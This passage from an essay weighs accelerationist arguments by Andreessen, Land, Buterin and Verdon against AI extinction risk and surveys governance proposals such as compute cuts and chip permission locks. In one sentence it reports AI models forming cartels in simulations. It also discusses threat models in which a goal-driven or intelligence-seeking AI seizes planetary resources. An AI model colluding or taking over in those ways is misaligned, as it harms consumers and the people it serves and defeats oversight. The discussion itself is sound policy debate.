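Andreessen also says that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and calls preventable deaths that AI would have prevented "a form of murder". We can take those deaths seriously without calling them murder. About 60 million people die each year, and roughly 8 billion are alive. Even if a one-year delay to AI caused all 60 million deaths, which is far more than anyone could reasonably expect, it would save more people than it killed if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This calculation leaves out people who haven't been born yet. Bostrom included them in a 2003 essay on delays to space colonisation, and calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. So even someone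 who valued very long-run growth above everything should put safety before speed if the danger is real and delay would reduce it.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Stubborn Attachments* that long-term growth and the stability of civilisation are both ethically important, according to the summary in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*. An economy that grows by 2% a year becomes 7.2 times as large in a century, compared with 2.7 times at 1%, so Cowen has good reason to care about small differences in growth rates. But the economy has to last the century to grow that much.

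### Whether the machine will go on serving people

Past growth benefited people partly because companies needed workers. Andreessen expects this to continue because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. He says this principle guarantees high employment in a free market, whatever the level of technology.

Comparative advantage explains why there can be gains from trade, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on their share. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and an AI can do it in one hour for $2. Nobody who could hire the AI would pay the person more than $2 for the job, or 20 cents an hour. There may be plenty of work at that wage, but nobody could pay rent with it. Andreessen could reply that AI will make rent almost free, and he does expect most prices to fall towards zero. If he is right,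 people will be fine, but because of the fall in prices rather than their jobs.

He also writes that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", but AI models repeatedly formed cartels in Andon Labs' unregulated simulations.

### Whether a clever machine would drop a silly goal

Land's more radical reply to the paperclip story is that a superintelligence would not stay devoted to paperclips. In blog posts from the 2010s, he argued that the only final goals are the aims Omohundro identified as useful to almost any AI, such as survival, efficiency and acquiring resources. He thought nature had never produced a final value except by exaggerating something that was once useful as a means. In his view, a system that used its intelligence only to become more intelligent would outcompete one that served any outside goal.

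Human behaviour is awkward evidence for this. Sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet many people now satisfy it while using contraception. That fits Land's claim about where values come from, but it also shows that intelligent creatures can understand what selection favoured and still pursue their own aims. A commenter on *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)* guesses that a hard-core accelerationist would call this a malfunction and say that humanity became misaligned with the universe when it developed love and friendship.

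The argument from competition also has a gap. A paperclip maximiser has good reason to improve its own intelligence, because doing so will eventually get it more paperclips. It could spend a thousand years doing nothing else, keep pace with Land's machine, and start making paperclips once it had no rivals left. Competition might favour patient machines, but a machine with almost any goal can be patient.

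Even if Land is right, people would be no safer. A machine that pursued only greater intelligence would seek more computing hardware, and it could use the whole planet to build it, like the machine Minsky imagined working on a mathematical conjecture.

### Choosing what to accelerate

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a middle position in an essay in November 2023, a few weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. He shares Andreessen's belief that technology has done enormous good, but thinks AI is different because it could become a new kind of mind that outcompetes ours. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%. His proposal, *d/acc*, is to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack. The *d* stands for both "defensive" and "decentralised". His examples include air filters and faster vaccines against pandemics,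 more secure software, and tools that help people check what they read.

The tumour argument doesn't apply to Buterin's position, because he judges each technology by its effects rather than by how fast it grows. But it can be hard to tell defence from attack. An air filter hurts nobody, while a model that finds security holes in software will help whichever side uses it first. That makes the model harder to classify than the F-16 in Leahy's question.

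In January 2025 Buterin added some emergency measures, starting with making people legally liable for harm from AI. If that wasn't enough, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two to give people time to prepare. He suggested fitting industrial-scale AI chips with a mechanism that stops them from working unless an international group renews its permission every week.

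Verdon wants nearly the opposite, a right to own computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms. He told Manifold in mid-2026 that he broadly supported the Trump administration's approach to AI, and that it would be best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works. He rejects a pause because he expects both America and China to break any agreement in secret. These views conflict with most of the proposals that followed in the autumn, including the ban on superintelligence that Sanders announced and the waiting periods that Amodei wants in law, though Amodei also opposes a complete pause.

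Verdon's best argument, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that stopping everyone from building dangerous AI would require giving somebody power over every large computer in the world, and such power attracts people who will abuse it. He thinks the greatest danger is one company or country getting far ahead of the rest. Soviet whaling gives him some support, since a state that answered to nobody hid what it was doing for decades. But some limits require much less power. A few companies train the most advanced American models, and a government can inspect those companies without searching people's homes.

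Verdon has moved a little in this direction. He used to favour pure decentralisation but now accepts that some central control is necessary. He says that because very little information reaches the top of a society, very few instructions should come back down. His example is the Federal Reserve, which makes a single choice and leaves the rest to companies. A rule that developers wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one would also set only a single number.
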